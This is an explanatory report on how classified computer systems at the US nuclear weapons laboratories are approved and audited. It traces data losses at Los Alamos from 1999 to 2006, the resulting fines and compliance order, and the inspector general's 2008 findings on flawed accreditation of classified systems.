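# How classified computing at US nuclear weapons laboratories is authorized and audited

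## Who runs, approves and checks classified computers at the weapons laboratories

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The federal government owns all three, and contractors operate them under the supervision of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy (DOE). Much of the weapons work runs on classified computers, some of them among the fastest in the world, on networks kept separate from the internet and the laboratories' unclassified systems. Before one of these computers may run, a federal official must sign an authority to operate, a written decision that approves its use and accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf. Several federal offices then check how well the laboratories protect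 the computers, and sometimes whether the approval was justified.

### What the machines compute

The United States no longer explodes nuclear weapons to test them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relies instead on test data and computer models to check the stockpile for problems. Scientists at Los Alamos use the classified network to analyze experiments that involve no nuclear explosion and to simulate how warheads and their delivery systems would perform, according to *Information Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The laboratory must also certify the weapons, so the accuracy of those simulations matters a great deal.

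Livermore's fastest machine, El Capitan, can perform 2.79 billion billion calculations a second at its peak. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) expected scientists from all three laboratories to use it for work on the ageing stockpile and on two warheads still in development, the W87-1 and the W93. The plans included AI assistants trained on classified data. In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) described El Capitan as a tool for modeling weapons at high resolution and estimating the uncertainty in their performance. Designers need to know how far off a simulation could be because they can't check it with a test explosion. China's LineShine replaced El Capitan as the world's fastest computer on the Top500 ranking in June 2026, as Shilov reported in *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US' El Capitan* (2026).

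Livermore's new Lynx cluster will take some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026). NNSA plans two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Livermore also houses the main data center for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment meant to speed up design work that several weapons sites share.

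### Restricted Data, Sigma categories and need to know

Most classified government information is classified because an official, acting under a presidential order, has judged that its release would harm national security. Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which places it in a legal category called Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Restricted Data has the same levels as other classified information (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), so laboratory documents use the label "Secret Restricted Data", generally for weapon design information.

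A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. To get access, the person must also have a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. The Department of Energy further restricts access to nuclear weapons data by dividing information on the theory, design, manufacture, storage, performance, effects and use of weapons into numbered Sigma categories. A physicist who has the right clearance and approval for one category is still not allowed to read files in another.

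In 2009 the classified network at Los Alamos connected more than 3,900 computers and devices and served about 3,800 users. The laboratory could use it to process Secret Restricted Data in Sigma categories 1 to 13, 15 and 20, but not Sigma 14 or Top Secret material. Users could also store less sensitive material there, including public information, and the laboratory protected all of it as Secret Restricted Data.

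Isolating the network does much to keep outsiders off it, but does not stop several thousand cleared insiders from seeing material they have no need to see. To prevent that, the laboratory needs controls inside the network. It has to reliably verify each user's identity, limit what each user may open, and keep logs that someone reads. GAO found weaknesses in all three at Los Alamos.

### From the contractor to headquarters

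The operating contractor, which may be a company or a consortium, buys, installs and runs the computers. The University of California operated Los Alamos alone from the 1940s until June 2006, when a consortium of the university and three engineering firms took over. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) counted seven such contractors at NNSA's eight laboratory and production sites. The contractor must appoint a security officer for each system it operates, manage the risks day to day and report incidents, but it can't approve its own systems.

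The authorizing official decides whether a classified system may operate. Under Order 205.1D, the current cybersecurity order of the Department of Energy (2024), this must be a senior federal employee with the authority to "formally assume responsibility and accountability for operating an information system". The official approves the security plans, accepts the risk that remains after the contractor has applied its controls, and decides when a change to the system requires a new approval. The contractor may not operate a system without an approved authority to operate. For intelligence systems at the laboratories, DOE's director of intelligence and counterintelligence, or a delegate, gives the approval instead.

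Suppose a contractor installs a new cluster for weapons simulations. Its staff write a system security plan, which defines the authorization boundary (the equipment, software and connections that the approval will cover) and lists the controls that protect them. Testers then find that one storage unit does not send its logs to the laboratory's monitoring system. The authorizing official can refuse to sign until the contractor fixes the fault. If the official judges the risk tolerable for three months, they can instead sign a conditional authority to operate and have the contractor enter the fault in its plan of action and milestones, the tracked list of known weaknesses. Once the contractor has fixed the fault, the official issues an unrestricted authority for the rest of the term. The real process, under the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology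 (NIST), has more steps but ends in the same choice. A system can therefore hold an authority to operate despite a long list of known faults, provided that a federal official has reviewed them and accepted the risk.

The value of the signature depends on how much the official knows, and most of that knowledge comes from the contractor. The NNSA field office at each laboratory (called the site office in older documents) matters because its federal staff oversee the contractor day to day, including its cybersecurity, and check that it keeps to its contract. NNSA sets written expectations for the contractor at the start of each fiscal year and grades its performance at the end, and in some cases the grade affects the contractor's fee. DOE can also fine a contractor for breaking the rules that protect Restricted Data.

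DOE issues the department-wide cybersecurity order, and the NNSA administrator may set additional policies for the agency unless the secretary of energy disapproves them. The administrator has delegated much of this work to NNSA's chief information officer. NNSA's *SD 200.1, Information Resources Management* (2023) describes the officer's powers. The agency's main cybersecurity rules are in NNSA's *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017), which adds detail to an earlier version of the department's order.

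NNSA officials told GAO that the agency treats supercomputers as ordinary information technology, like office computers and cloud services. The chief information officer therefore oversees their security, so the people who most want a new supercomputer running do not write its security rules. The weapons programs are responsible for the electronics inside the warheads.

Classified machines have a distinct legal status. Federal law has a category of national security systems, which includes systems for intelligence, for commanding military forces and for equipment integral to a weapon. DOE places all its classified systems in that category, so they must meet the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body chaired by the Defense Department, as well as DOE's own rules.

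A DOE order binds a laboratory's contractor through an attachment of contractor requirements, which becomes part of its contract. When the department replaces an order, the old attachment stays in force until the parties change the contract, so a new order can be in effect at the department before it binds the laboratory.

### Who checks, and what they may publish

Everyone described so far has a stake in the system running. Congress added an outside check in FISMA, the federal information security law it passed in 2002 and rewrote in 2014. Under section 3555 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, every agency must have an independent evaluation of its information security each year, including tests on a representative subset of its systems.

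Under the same section, an agency's inspector general generally performs the evaluation or picks an outside auditor to do it. DOE's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is part of the department but works independently of its management. The part of the evaluation that covers national security systems, however, may be done "only by an entity designated by the agency head". At DOE, the Office of Enterprise Assessments does this part through its Office of Cyber Assessments (EA-60), which evaluates the national security and intelligence systems of both DOE and NNSA, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments Program Plan* (2025).

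There is a sensible case for having EA-60, rather than the inspector general, do the yearly evaluation of classified systems. A list of vulnerabilities in a nuclear weapons network would be very useful to a spy, and Congress required whoever evaluates such systems to protect that information. A specialist office with cleared staff is an obvious choice. However, EA-60 is less independent than the inspector general. It is outside NNSA and has no part in running the laboratories, but it is still an office of the department it assesses, and the law lets the head of that department choose the evaluator.

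The split applies only to that yearly evaluation. The OIG can still audit classified computing at other times, and in 2007 and 2008 it examined how the department approved its classified systems. GAO can also examine both sides. FISMA requires the head of GAO to report to Congress periodically on agencies' information security, but GAO's detailed studies of the weapons laboratories have tended to follow requests, which can come years apart. Leaders of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested the 2009 study of the Los Alamos classified network. The 2022 study of NNSA and its contractors responded to a provision in the classified annex to a Senate committee report and to other requests.

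The results that the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (OIG) publishes each year concern unclassified systems. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covers fiscal year 2024, when OIG staff tested controls at 29 locations and reported 123 recommendations, of which 79 were new and 44 were left over from earlier years. At one location they found more than 120 critical or high-risk vulnerabilities, all from unsupported software, on 58 of the 62 workstations they tested. The OIG withheld the names of the sites, so a reader can't tell whether those workstations were at a weapons laboratory.

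The public gets less information about classified systems. Under section 3555, the yearly results that DOE sends to the White House budget office include only a summary and assessment of the part on national security systems, which the budget office summarizes again for Congress. GAO reported on Los Alamos in two versions. The classified version, from July 2009, gave specific examples of the weaknesses and recommended fixes. The public version, from October 2009, covered the areas of weakness, the management failures behind them and the money spent, but gave no examples of flaws. It shows that Los Alamos had trouble controlling what its users could open, but not which systems were affected or how easily someone could have exploited the weaknesses.

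The long public list of faults in DOE's unclassified systems is poor evidence about the condition of its classified ones. The OIG evaluation that produced 123 recommendations did not examine classified systems. Those systems might be in better condition, because they have stricter rules and fewer access points. They might equally run the same unsupported software, with less pressure to replace it because nobody outside can reach the machines.

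## Losses of classified data at Los Alamos and the government's response, 1999 to 2007

Most of what the public knows about classified computing at Los Alamos comes from losses of data, several of which came to light between 1999 and 2006. In the best-known cases, people with clearances copied data onto portable media, or the laboratory lost track of a drive or disk that already held it. None of these cases involved an outsider breaking into the classified network. After the last one, the secretary of energy ordered the laboratory to get new approval for every classified system it ran.

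### Weapons codes on nine tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked on computer codes used to develop thermonuclear weapons in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs them. In March 1999, while the FBI was investigating whether he had passed warhead secrets to China, the government learned that he had built a private library of weapons codes on portable tapes. Prosecutors said Lee made the tapes between 1993 and 1997, though GAO's later summaries date the copying to 1999 and mention disks.

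Los Alamos separated its classified ("red") computing from its open ("green") network, but a user could move files from one to the other. According to Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000), an account of the court testimony, Lee moved classified files into his personal directory on the green side. He then sent them, marked as unclassified, to a workstation in another division and copied them to tape from the open side. Prosecutors counted 19 collections of files containing Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, 17 of which he put on nine tapes. The files totaled about 806 megabytes, equivalent to more than 400,000 pages.

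In their indictment of Wen Ho Lee, filed in U.S. District Court, prosecutors stated that X Division's open network could hold no classified information. The computers let Lee move files to that network, so the rule depended on people obeying it. It also depended on somebody having labeled the files correctly. The Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information he moved as not classified at the time, although prosecutors called it Restricted Data. Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, testified that nobody ever had a reason to move weapon source code to the unclassified network.

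Los Alamos also had a monitoring system, Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording (NADIR), that built a profile of each scientist's daily computer use and flagged departures from it. NADIR flagged Lee's copying in 1993. An Energy Department official knew of the alert but did not act on it or tell the FBI, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). The department replied that NADIR was new, that it flagged about 180 users a week, and that many scientists were moving data because the computing environment was changing. The subcommittee thought that counterintelligence staff could still have checked the flagged names against the people already under investigation. That seems right, because even if staff could not interview 180 people a week, they could easily have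 compared 180 names with a short list, and the FBI had an open case on Lee in 1994. The records of the 1994 alerts were missing by the time the subcommittee asked for them.

The Justice Department charged Lee with 59 felony counts in December 1999 but never with espionage. He spent 278 days in jail, at first in solitary confinement for all but one hour a week. His lawyer suggested that Lee might have wanted to avoid opening and closing a safe every morning and night. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping a tape, and the government dropped the other 58. At the hearing, Judge James Parker told Lee that his detention conditions had "terribly wronged" him and that the executive branch had led the judge astray when it argued for them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). Parker also noted that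 the government agreed to release Lee shortly before it had to give the judge a large volume of documents to review.

In its *Statement for the Record* on Lee's plea, the FBI still described his conduct as an "elaborate scheme" that was neither careless nor innocent. Lee swore that he had never let anyone else have the tapes. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee, which blamed both Lee and the investigators, concluded that the whole truth would probably never come out.

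In April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for two weeks and ordered them to make it physically impossible to move classified information to unclassified systems. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2006), by the department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, recounts that the orders of that period addressed the method Lee had used and also called for stringent controls on any port through which someone could download files. The 2006 theft would have been much harder if Los Alamos had carried out that instruction everywhere.

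### Drives and disks that went missing

In 2000 Los Alamos lost two hard drives holding nuclear weapon design information. They belonged to the kit of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear and radiological threats. A staff member found them on June 16 behind a photocopier near the vault where they should have been. In *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne*, the laboratory's director told Congress he was "angry and frustrated" because the laboratory had made many improvements in the previous year, with a strong emphasis on cybersecurity.

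The data was on an object that a person could carry away, so better network security could not have helped much. Its safety depended on the vault, on who could enter it and on whether anyone recorded what they took. In 2001, GAO reviewed how Los Alamos and Sandia decided who had a need to know. According to Friedman's summary, some managers wrote a specific justification for each person, while others gave hundreds of staff long-term approval to see everything in a vault or on a computer system. When that many people have access, it is hard to work out who took a missing drive.

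Richardson told the Senate that he had no evidence of espionage and that the department would encrypt classified information on drives from then on, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). Encryption prevents someone who finds a misplaced drive from reading it without the key, but it does little to stop an employee who has the key. Former senator Warren Rudman, who chaired the presidential panel that had reviewed the laboratories' security a year earlier, complained that the department had paid too little attention to the panel's report.

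In 2003 and 2004, Los Alamos failed several times to account for classified disks and removable drives. In one case, it could not find nine items during a move to another building. The department concluded that the items had probably been destroyed before the move, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (January 2008). If so, no secrets escaped, but the inventory was at fault because it could not show whether the missing items had been destroyed or stolen.

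The worst disruption came in July 2004. Within a few weeks, staff reported two classified disks missing and a laser accident partially blinded a student. GAO found that in both cases employees had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. The director stopped all but the most critical work on July 16. A week later, the deputy secretary of energy halted operations across the department that used classified disks and drives. Most facilities resumed work within six weeks, but the Los Alamos shutdown lasted up to ten months. Teams there identified more than 3,400 security and safety issues. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA estimated it at no more than $370 million. GAO considered neither estimate reliable because the laboratory had not tracked the time its staff spent on the shutdown.

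### A thumb drive from a scanning project

On October 17, 2006, local police were called to the home of a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor. They found a USB thumb drive holding images of classified documents, along with several hundred printed pages with classified markings. The case had begun as a drug investigation. The secretary of energy, Samuel Bodman, asked the department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, to find out how the material had left the laboratory. Friedman's staff interviewed more than 80 people, and he reported his findings in November.

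The employee had been scanning classified documents so that weapons designers could search them electronically. She worked in a vault-type room, which was secured and held classified documents, removable media and computers. The project ran from September 2005 to August 2006 and was one of 95 such archiving efforts at the laboratory. The documents left the room in two ways.

The woman who stole the electronic files used a thumb drive. The classified computers in the room sat in unlocked racks, and nobody had disabled any of their USB or high-speed serial (FireWire) ports. Workers routinely reached into the racks to reset the machines, which may have made her presence there seem normal. Los Alamos had bought locking racks after a security incident in 2002, but then decided it did not need to lock racks inside vaults because the machines in them contained no removable media. According to Friedman,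 locks would most likely have prevented the theft of the electronic files.

Locks would not have prevented the loss of the printed pages, which required a different control. The employee's job was to scan and index, and she had no need to print, but the laboratory gave her access to a fast classified printer because it routinely did so for every user in the room. Her colleagues said they could not have heard the printer over the noise of the room.

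In March and April 2006, before the theft, a group responsible for setting up computers discussed the danger of open ports in emails copied to NNSA's Los Alamos field office. One member wrote that it "would be a simple matter" to plug a recording device into an open port. Some offices had covered their ports with tamper-indicating tape and others had disabled them in software, but the laboratory never adopted a solution for the whole site. After the theft, managers found open ports in many of the laboratory's more than 2,700 classified work areas.

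Friedman's staff inspected the room, so his account of its condition is strong. His account of the repairs is weaker because he had no time to verify the laboratory's claim that it had since secured virtually all of its vulnerable USB ports.

### What the approvals had missed

The federal government had approved the room's computers for operation, a step then called accreditation, based on a security plan and tests of its controls. Friedman found faults at each stage.

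The room's security plan omitted the classified printer, three scanners that the subcontractor had brought in, another scanner, and an unclassified computer that still worked. The officials who accredited the room therefore never considered what those devices could do. The omissions were partly due to confusion over the rules. One laboratory official told security officers to list a device only if it cost enough to go on the property register, while another said that the plan should cover everything except small items like a mouse or keyboard. Price is a poor guide to risk, since a cheap device with a memory can be used to remove as much data as an expensive one.

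In June 2006 a group of system administrators tested the plan and also failed to notice the open ports, the missing devices and the subcontractor's equipment. The laboratory's security manager, who passed plans to the federal officials, did not have to visit the room.

The people who should have caught this between tests often checked their own work. NNSA policy called for separation of duties, meaning that whoever checks a system's security should not also administer it. One person did both jobs in the scanning room. With about 80 percent of the laboratory's organizations reporting, 62 percent of the people identified could have been supervising their own work. A laboratory official argued that a 1999 Energy Department manual did not require separation at the level of protection Los Alamos used, and that there was no money for it. Friedman answered that the manual conflicted with NNSA's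 newer guidance and with government-wide guidance. Money was a constraint, though. One security officer, responsible for a classified network spread over 22 square miles, had never heard of the scanning project and had handed nearly all of the job to alternates whom the officer considered inexperienced.

In fiscal years 2005 and 2006, the field office had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to review the contractor's systems. These staff read the plans and accredited the systems but did not have time to inspect them in person. The department's independent inspectors normally examined the laboratory's classified systems every two years but had not completed an inspection for about four years. They blamed much of the delay on the 2004 shutdown and on a freeze on reviews while the laboratory changed contractors. The shutdown and the change of contractors were both responses to earlier security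 failures.

Friedman still put most of the blame on the employee, who had received security training and apparently chose to ignore it. The laboratory's contractor counted at least 11 security requirements that she had deliberately broken. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and said that she had taken the files to catch up on her work, according to the student newspaper Daily Nexus. Lee's lawyer offered a similar defense, and controls that work only against spies would miss employees who take files home to work.

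Friedman made 12 recommendations on computer security and others on security clearances. The most important one for the approval process was that contractor staff and federal officials should physically inspect a system before it receives an authority to operate, and periodically afterwards.

### A new agency and a new contractor

Congress had already tried to fix the management of the laboratories by reorganizing it. In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which Rudman chaired, called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and urged Congress to put nuclear weapons under a semi-autonomous or independent agency. Congress voted that September to create NNSA, which came into being on March 1, 2000.

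Friedman found that the department had carried out the 1999 instruction on ports at the three laboratories but had never written it into its own cybersecurity policy or NNSA's. Such an instruction is easily forgotten when computers, managers and contractors change, and by 2006 all three had changed at Los Alamos.

Partly in response to the security losses, the department decided in 2003 to open the University of California's contract to competition. A consortium, Los Alamos National Security, took over in June 2006, in the middle of the scanning project. It listed cybersecurity as a pre-existing problem that it lacked the money to fix quickly, because the university had put in place only a small fraction of NNSA's requirements. In September the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned that a planned 30 percent cut in cybersecurity funding would endanger classified information.

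The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted Los Alamos to move to classified computing without removable media. It wrote to Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman that the department had long promised this move but had not made it. GAO reported in January 2008 that the laboratory had cut the number of classified disks and drives it had to track individually from 87,000 to 4,472. The reduction left fewer items to lose but did not prevent anyone from bringing in new ones.

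### Fines for two contractors

The department can fine a contractor under section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act and the rules that implement it in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 824). It investigates and sends the contractor a preliminary notice of violation with a proposed penalty. The contractor may reply in writing. If the department isn't persuaded, it issues a final notice, and the contractor must accept it, ask for a hearing or go to court.

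On July 13, 2007, NNSA sent preliminary notices to both operators. It proposed penalties of $3 million for the university, for five violations, and $300,000 for the new consortium, which had run the laboratory for only the last months of the scanning project. The consortium allegedly violated rules on classifying information and a series of security manuals, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007). The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, reported that NNSA faulted the university for having no physical checks or escorts to stop people removing material from the vault-type room. The department also said that it had raised the issue of the ports with the university in March 2006, and that the university had not dealt with them by the end of May, when its contract ran out.

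The university contested the preliminary notice without success. In September, NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation Issued to the University of California* (2007) kept the penalty at $3 million. In December the university offered to pay $2.8 million, accept responsibility and drop its plan to go to court, and NNSA (2007) agreed. The fine was small compared with the laboratory's budget that year, which was about $2.7 billion. That comparison understates the effect on the university, because a contractor does not keep the budget, but the fine was also small compared with the cost of the 2004 shutdown.

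### The Compliance Order of July 2007

The fines punished past violations, but the same rules also let the secretary order a contractor to take specific corrective steps. In *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures*, issued on July 12, Bodman (2007) required the consortium to take 14 such steps. Each violation of the order could bring a fine of up to $100,000 a day, so a single missed step could match the university's original $3 million penalty after 30 days. The consortium had 15 days to appeal, but an appeal would not suspend the order.

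| No. | What the contractor had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start changing the laboratory's attitude to security | Immediately |
| 2 | Analyze every reported classified and cybersecurity deficiency since 1999 | 30 days |
| 3 | Review all classified and cybersecurity problems and their causes | 30 days |
| 4 | Plan a better process for resolving deficiencies | 45 days |
| 5 | Write a single corrective action plan | 60 days |
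| 6 | Assess its own compliance with federal cybersecurity standards | August 17, 2007 |
| 7 | Publish a policy covering all current cybersecurity requirements | August 30, 2007 |
| 8 | Put all of NNSA's cybersecurity policy letters into effect | March 31, 2008 |
| 9 | Get all unclassified systems accredited, and all classified systems reaccredited | September 30 and December 12, 2008 |
| 10 | Set up a certification program for vault-type rooms, with searches at entry and exit | August 1, 2007 |
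| 11 | Open a prototype "Super" vault-type room | September 28, 2007 |
| 12 | Report an independent assessment of the actions due by August 30, 2007 | November 1, 2007 |
| 13 | Report an independent assessment of the remaining actions | February 12, 2008 |
| 14 | Brief NNSA and the department's enforcement office on progress | Quarterly |

The third action targeted the cause common to the 1999 and 2006 cases. Bodman told the consortium to address its reliance on "administrative rather than engineered" controls, meaning rules against actions that a lock or a disabled port could prevent. The Super vault-type room was based on the same idea. It would bring classified work areas, servers and storage together under one set of controls, so that the laboratory could close many of its scattered rooms.

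Bodman's most sweeping demand was the reaccreditation of every classified system at Los Alamos, including those that had never lost data. He had good reason, since federal officials had accredited the scanning room from a plan that left out equipment in the room. The weakness in his remedy was that the new approvals would come from the same process. The contractor would write the plans, and a federal office that had recently been too short of staff to inspect systems would review them. After the theft, the field office told Friedman that it had reconsidered its staffing and planned to start visiting systems.

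Bodman's timetable set the second independent assessment for February 12, 2008, ten months before the deadline for reaccrediting the classified systems. Unless the contractor finished very early, the assessors could not confirm that the systems had been reaccredited, which was the most important action. In June 2008, GAO warned in a second report, *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), that the actions the laboratory proposed under the order would all end by that December, and that NNSA's yearly performance evaluations, which helped set the contractor's fee, did too little to reward lasting improvements in security.

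The laboratory still put great effort into the work. *Lab closing out Security Compliance Order* (2008), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's staff magazine, quotes one person comparing it to a "tsunami". In January 2009 NNSA's field office formally confirmed that the contractor had completed all 14 actions on time, and the department imposed no further penalties. GAO, which was by then running its own tests of the classified network, still found significant weaknesses.

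## The Inspector General's audits of the accreditation process, 2007 to 2008

Bodman ordered Los Alamos to get new approvals for its classified systems through a process that the whole department used. The DOE Office of Inspector General audited that process twice, first for unclassified systems and then for classified ones. According to its *Certification and Accreditation of the Department's National Security Information Systems* (2008), many of the 65 classified systems that auditors reviewed at six sites lacked proper approval. Some security plans left out equipment or known risks, and one federal official had not specifically approved most of the plans for his site. Almost two years after the theft at Los Alamos, the auditors thought the department could be at risk of similar losses.

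### How certification and accreditation worked

Accreditation followed certification, the testing of a system's security controls. NSTISSC, an interagency committee, set the minimum national standards for both in *National Information Assurance Certification and Accreditation Process (NIACAP)* (2000). DOE applied them to its own classified systems through *DOE M 205.1-4, National Security System Manual* (2007), which it approved four months after Friedman's report on the theft. DeVault sent the manual to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Revised Department of Energy Requirements for Accreditation of Classified Cyber Systems* (2008), because DOE also accredited classified computers at some companies that the commission licenses.

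A contractor that wanted to run a classified system first had to define the system's accreditation boundary, now called the authorization boundary. The most sensitive information inside the boundary determined the system's protection index, from 1 to 7, which set the minimum controls. A computer holding Secret Restricted Data in the more common Sigma categories had an index of 4, and one holding Top Secret material had an index of 6 or 7.

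Next, the contractor wrote a system security plan explaining how the system met each control. To avoid repetition, a laboratory with hundreds of machines could describe a shared control once and refer to that description elsewhere. It could also write a master plan for the site with a sub-plan for each system or type of system. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Identifying Cyber Security Requirements for Classified Systems* (2011), for instance, a site had one master plan and further plans for types such as standalone computers and isolated networks.

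The contractor tested the controls and recorded the results. A certifier then checked the documents, repeated a sample of the contractor's tests and chose some controls to test separately. The certifier could be the authorizing official (whom the manual called the Designated Approving Authority) or an agent.

The authorizing official made the final decision. The NNSA administrator and the Department of Energy's under secretaries held this authority and could delegate it to senior federal officials, who could not delegate it again. The department's *Certification and Accreditation (TMR-2)* allowed an official who wasn't ready to give full approval to give an interim one. In the Office of Science's procedure, the official could also withdraw an approval at any time if the contractor fell behind on fixing known weaknesses.

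An accreditation lasted three years, unless the system's security requirements changed significantly before then. The manual that the Department of Energy (1999) issued after the Wen Ho Lee case had set the same term. When the new manual came out in March 2007, systems already approved kept their approval until it was due for renewal. This was practical, since nobody could reaccredit every classified system at once, but a system approved just before the change could run under the old rules until 2010.

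### Risks missing from the plans

The auditors worked from October 2007 to May 2008. They visited three NNSA sites, one Office of Environmental Management site and one Office of Science site, and collected information from an Office of Nuclear Energy site. They chose the 65 systems by judgment instead of at random, so their percentages apply only to those systems. They gave the names of the sites and systems only to Department of Energy officials. The department also lists three restricted companion reports from June 2008, including *Certification and Accreditation of The Office of Science National Security Systems (NNSA)*, but has published only their titles.

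The most widespread problem was a lack of separation of duties, which Friedman had also found at Los Alamos. At five of the sites, security officers had administrator access on 31 of the 56 systems the auditors reviewed, although the manual barred them from acting as system administrators. Officials at two NNSA sites told the auditors that many systems outside the sample had the same arrangement.

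A security officer with administrator access could copy files and then alter the audit records, and the same officer would be responsible for detecting it. As another safeguard, the manual required both the security officer and the administrator to be present when anyone changed the audit records. This rule applied only to systems with an index of 5 or above, and the Los Alamos classified network would have had an index of 4.

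The security plans did not mention the overlap between the two jobs or any extra controls to make up for it, so an authorizing official who read one would probably have assumed that someone independent was watching the administrators. Officials at the Office of Science site acknowledged that the lack of separation nullified several other controls, including the protection of USB ports on classified computers. A person who controls a computer's settings can usually turn a blocked port back on.

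At some locations, classified and unclassified systems operated in the same environment, so someone could move classified data to an unclassified machine, as Lee had done at Los Alamos. An official who knew about the arrangement might have asked for more controls or told the contractor to separate the machines, but the plans did not always record it.

At one NNSA site, users could set their own passwords outside the automated controls, and nobody checked whether the passwords were strong. The department required computer-generated passwords on classified systems. Site officials left the practice out of their security plans because they did not think it was a risk, but that decision belonged to the authorizing official. An official can't review a contractor's judgment about risks that the contractor leaves out of the plan.

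### Systems and equipment that no official approved

At one NNSA site, the authorizing official approved a master security plan and one sub-plan but did not specifically approve the other 22 sub-plans. He relied on the contractor's officials to certify those plans. Some covered supercomputers or classified networks, and others covered single machines that staff used to transfer files between the classified and unclassified sides. The auditors did not name the site, but it had classified supercomputers, so it was probably one of the three weapons laboratories.

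The department allowed master plans for systems with similar operating environments because an official learns little from reading 300 nearly identical plans for 300 identical workstations. A supercomputer and a file-transfer machine, however, have little in common, and someone who understands the risks of one could still know almost nothing about the risks of the other. The supercomputer holds a great deal of weapons data and serves many users, who may not all have a need to know the same things. The transfer machine may hold very little data, but it is one of the few places where classified data can cross to an unclassified system.

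The official could not have known which risks he was accepting on the systems under those 22 sub-plans. In practice the contractor had approved its own systems, though the department's rules did not allow it to.

Some plans also omitted equipment that was part of the system. The security plan for one system at an NNSA site did not explicitly approve any of the system's ten servers for operation. Plans at other sites left out USB scanners, a camera, and network and desktop printers. In most of these cases the authorizing official had not approved the additions.

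An incomplete inventory weakens every later step of the approval. The certifier tests the system that the plan describes, so the ten servers could easily go untested. The official then accepts the risk of a smaller system than the one running. If someone later discovers a flaw in that model of server, a security officer who checks the plan for affected machines won't find any. The auditors noted that their earlier inquiry at Los Alamos had found an unapproved network device that may have contributed to the theft.

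The auditors found that sites had made significant security changes without an official's approval because the department had not clearly told contractors which changes needed it, so the contractors were not entirely to blame.

### Contingency plans for 19 systems out of 65

A contingency plan explains how a site would recover a system and its data after a disaster. NNSA and the department's chief information officer had told sites to have documented and tested plans for at least 80 percent of their systems by July 2005. About three years after that deadline, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that sites had developed plans for only 19 of the 65 systems, or 29 percent, and that classified networks with hundreds of users were among those without one. For many of the systems without plans, sites either did not require backups or kept them in the same building as the original data, sometimes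 in the same room.

A missing contingency plan matters even though it would not help a thief, because the official who grants authority to operate accepts the risk of losing a system as well as the risk of leaking its data. Without a plan, the official doesn't know how long a fire would stop the work or how much of it would be permanently lost. Some sites had not fully identified their critical systems or decided which to restore first.

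The department's manual gave sites little reason to write contingency plans quickly. It set a minimum rating for the harm that would follow if classified information leaked, was corrupted or became unavailable. The minimum for unavailability was "very low" for every type of classified information, including Top Secret Restricted Data, although sites still had to check that they could restore their data. Backups also add security work, because each one is another copy of classified data that the site must guard. However, one NNSA laboratory had contingency plans for all of its systems in the sample, so the requirement was achievable.

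### New approvals under old rules

Many of the systems the auditors examined had been newly approved with old controls because a department-wide rule had to pass through several documents before it reached an individual computer. After the department issued a manual, NNSA and the other large program offices each had to write the manual's requirements into a program cyber security plan. Each site then had to write them into its own plan before they appeared in a system's security plan.

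The department wanted sites to follow the new manual by July 2007, but NNSA had not updated its program plan when the auditors visited its sites, so the sites kept using the old requirements. One NNSA site reaccredited 18 systems after the manual came out, and none of their security plans called for separation of duties or two-factor authentication (such as a physical device plus a password). Another NNSA site accredited 10 networks and nearly 300 workstations, none of which had to meet the new requirements.

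A system could count as newly accredited when it met only requirements that the department had already replaced, so headquarters could not assume that a newly accredited system met the current ones. The official who signed the approval may still have known exactly what the system lacked. Officials at the site with the 18 systems said they would add the new controls when each system next came up for reaccreditation, up to three years later. A system approved in early 2008 could have gone without two-factor authentication until 2011, the year the department replaced the manual.

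NNSA's delay was only part of the problem. Two NNSA sites updated their local plans more than six months after the manual came out but left out the new requirements, which their contracts obliged them to include. At the three sites outside NNSA, the program offices had updated their plans, but none of the systems accredited afterwards fully met them.

Officials at headquarters and at the sites complained that the new requirements were too vague to carry out. The complaint was fair for some requirements, because the manual left blanks for each site to fill in, such as how it would block unauthorized use of ports. But the rule on separation of duties was not vague.

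### Overseers who knew

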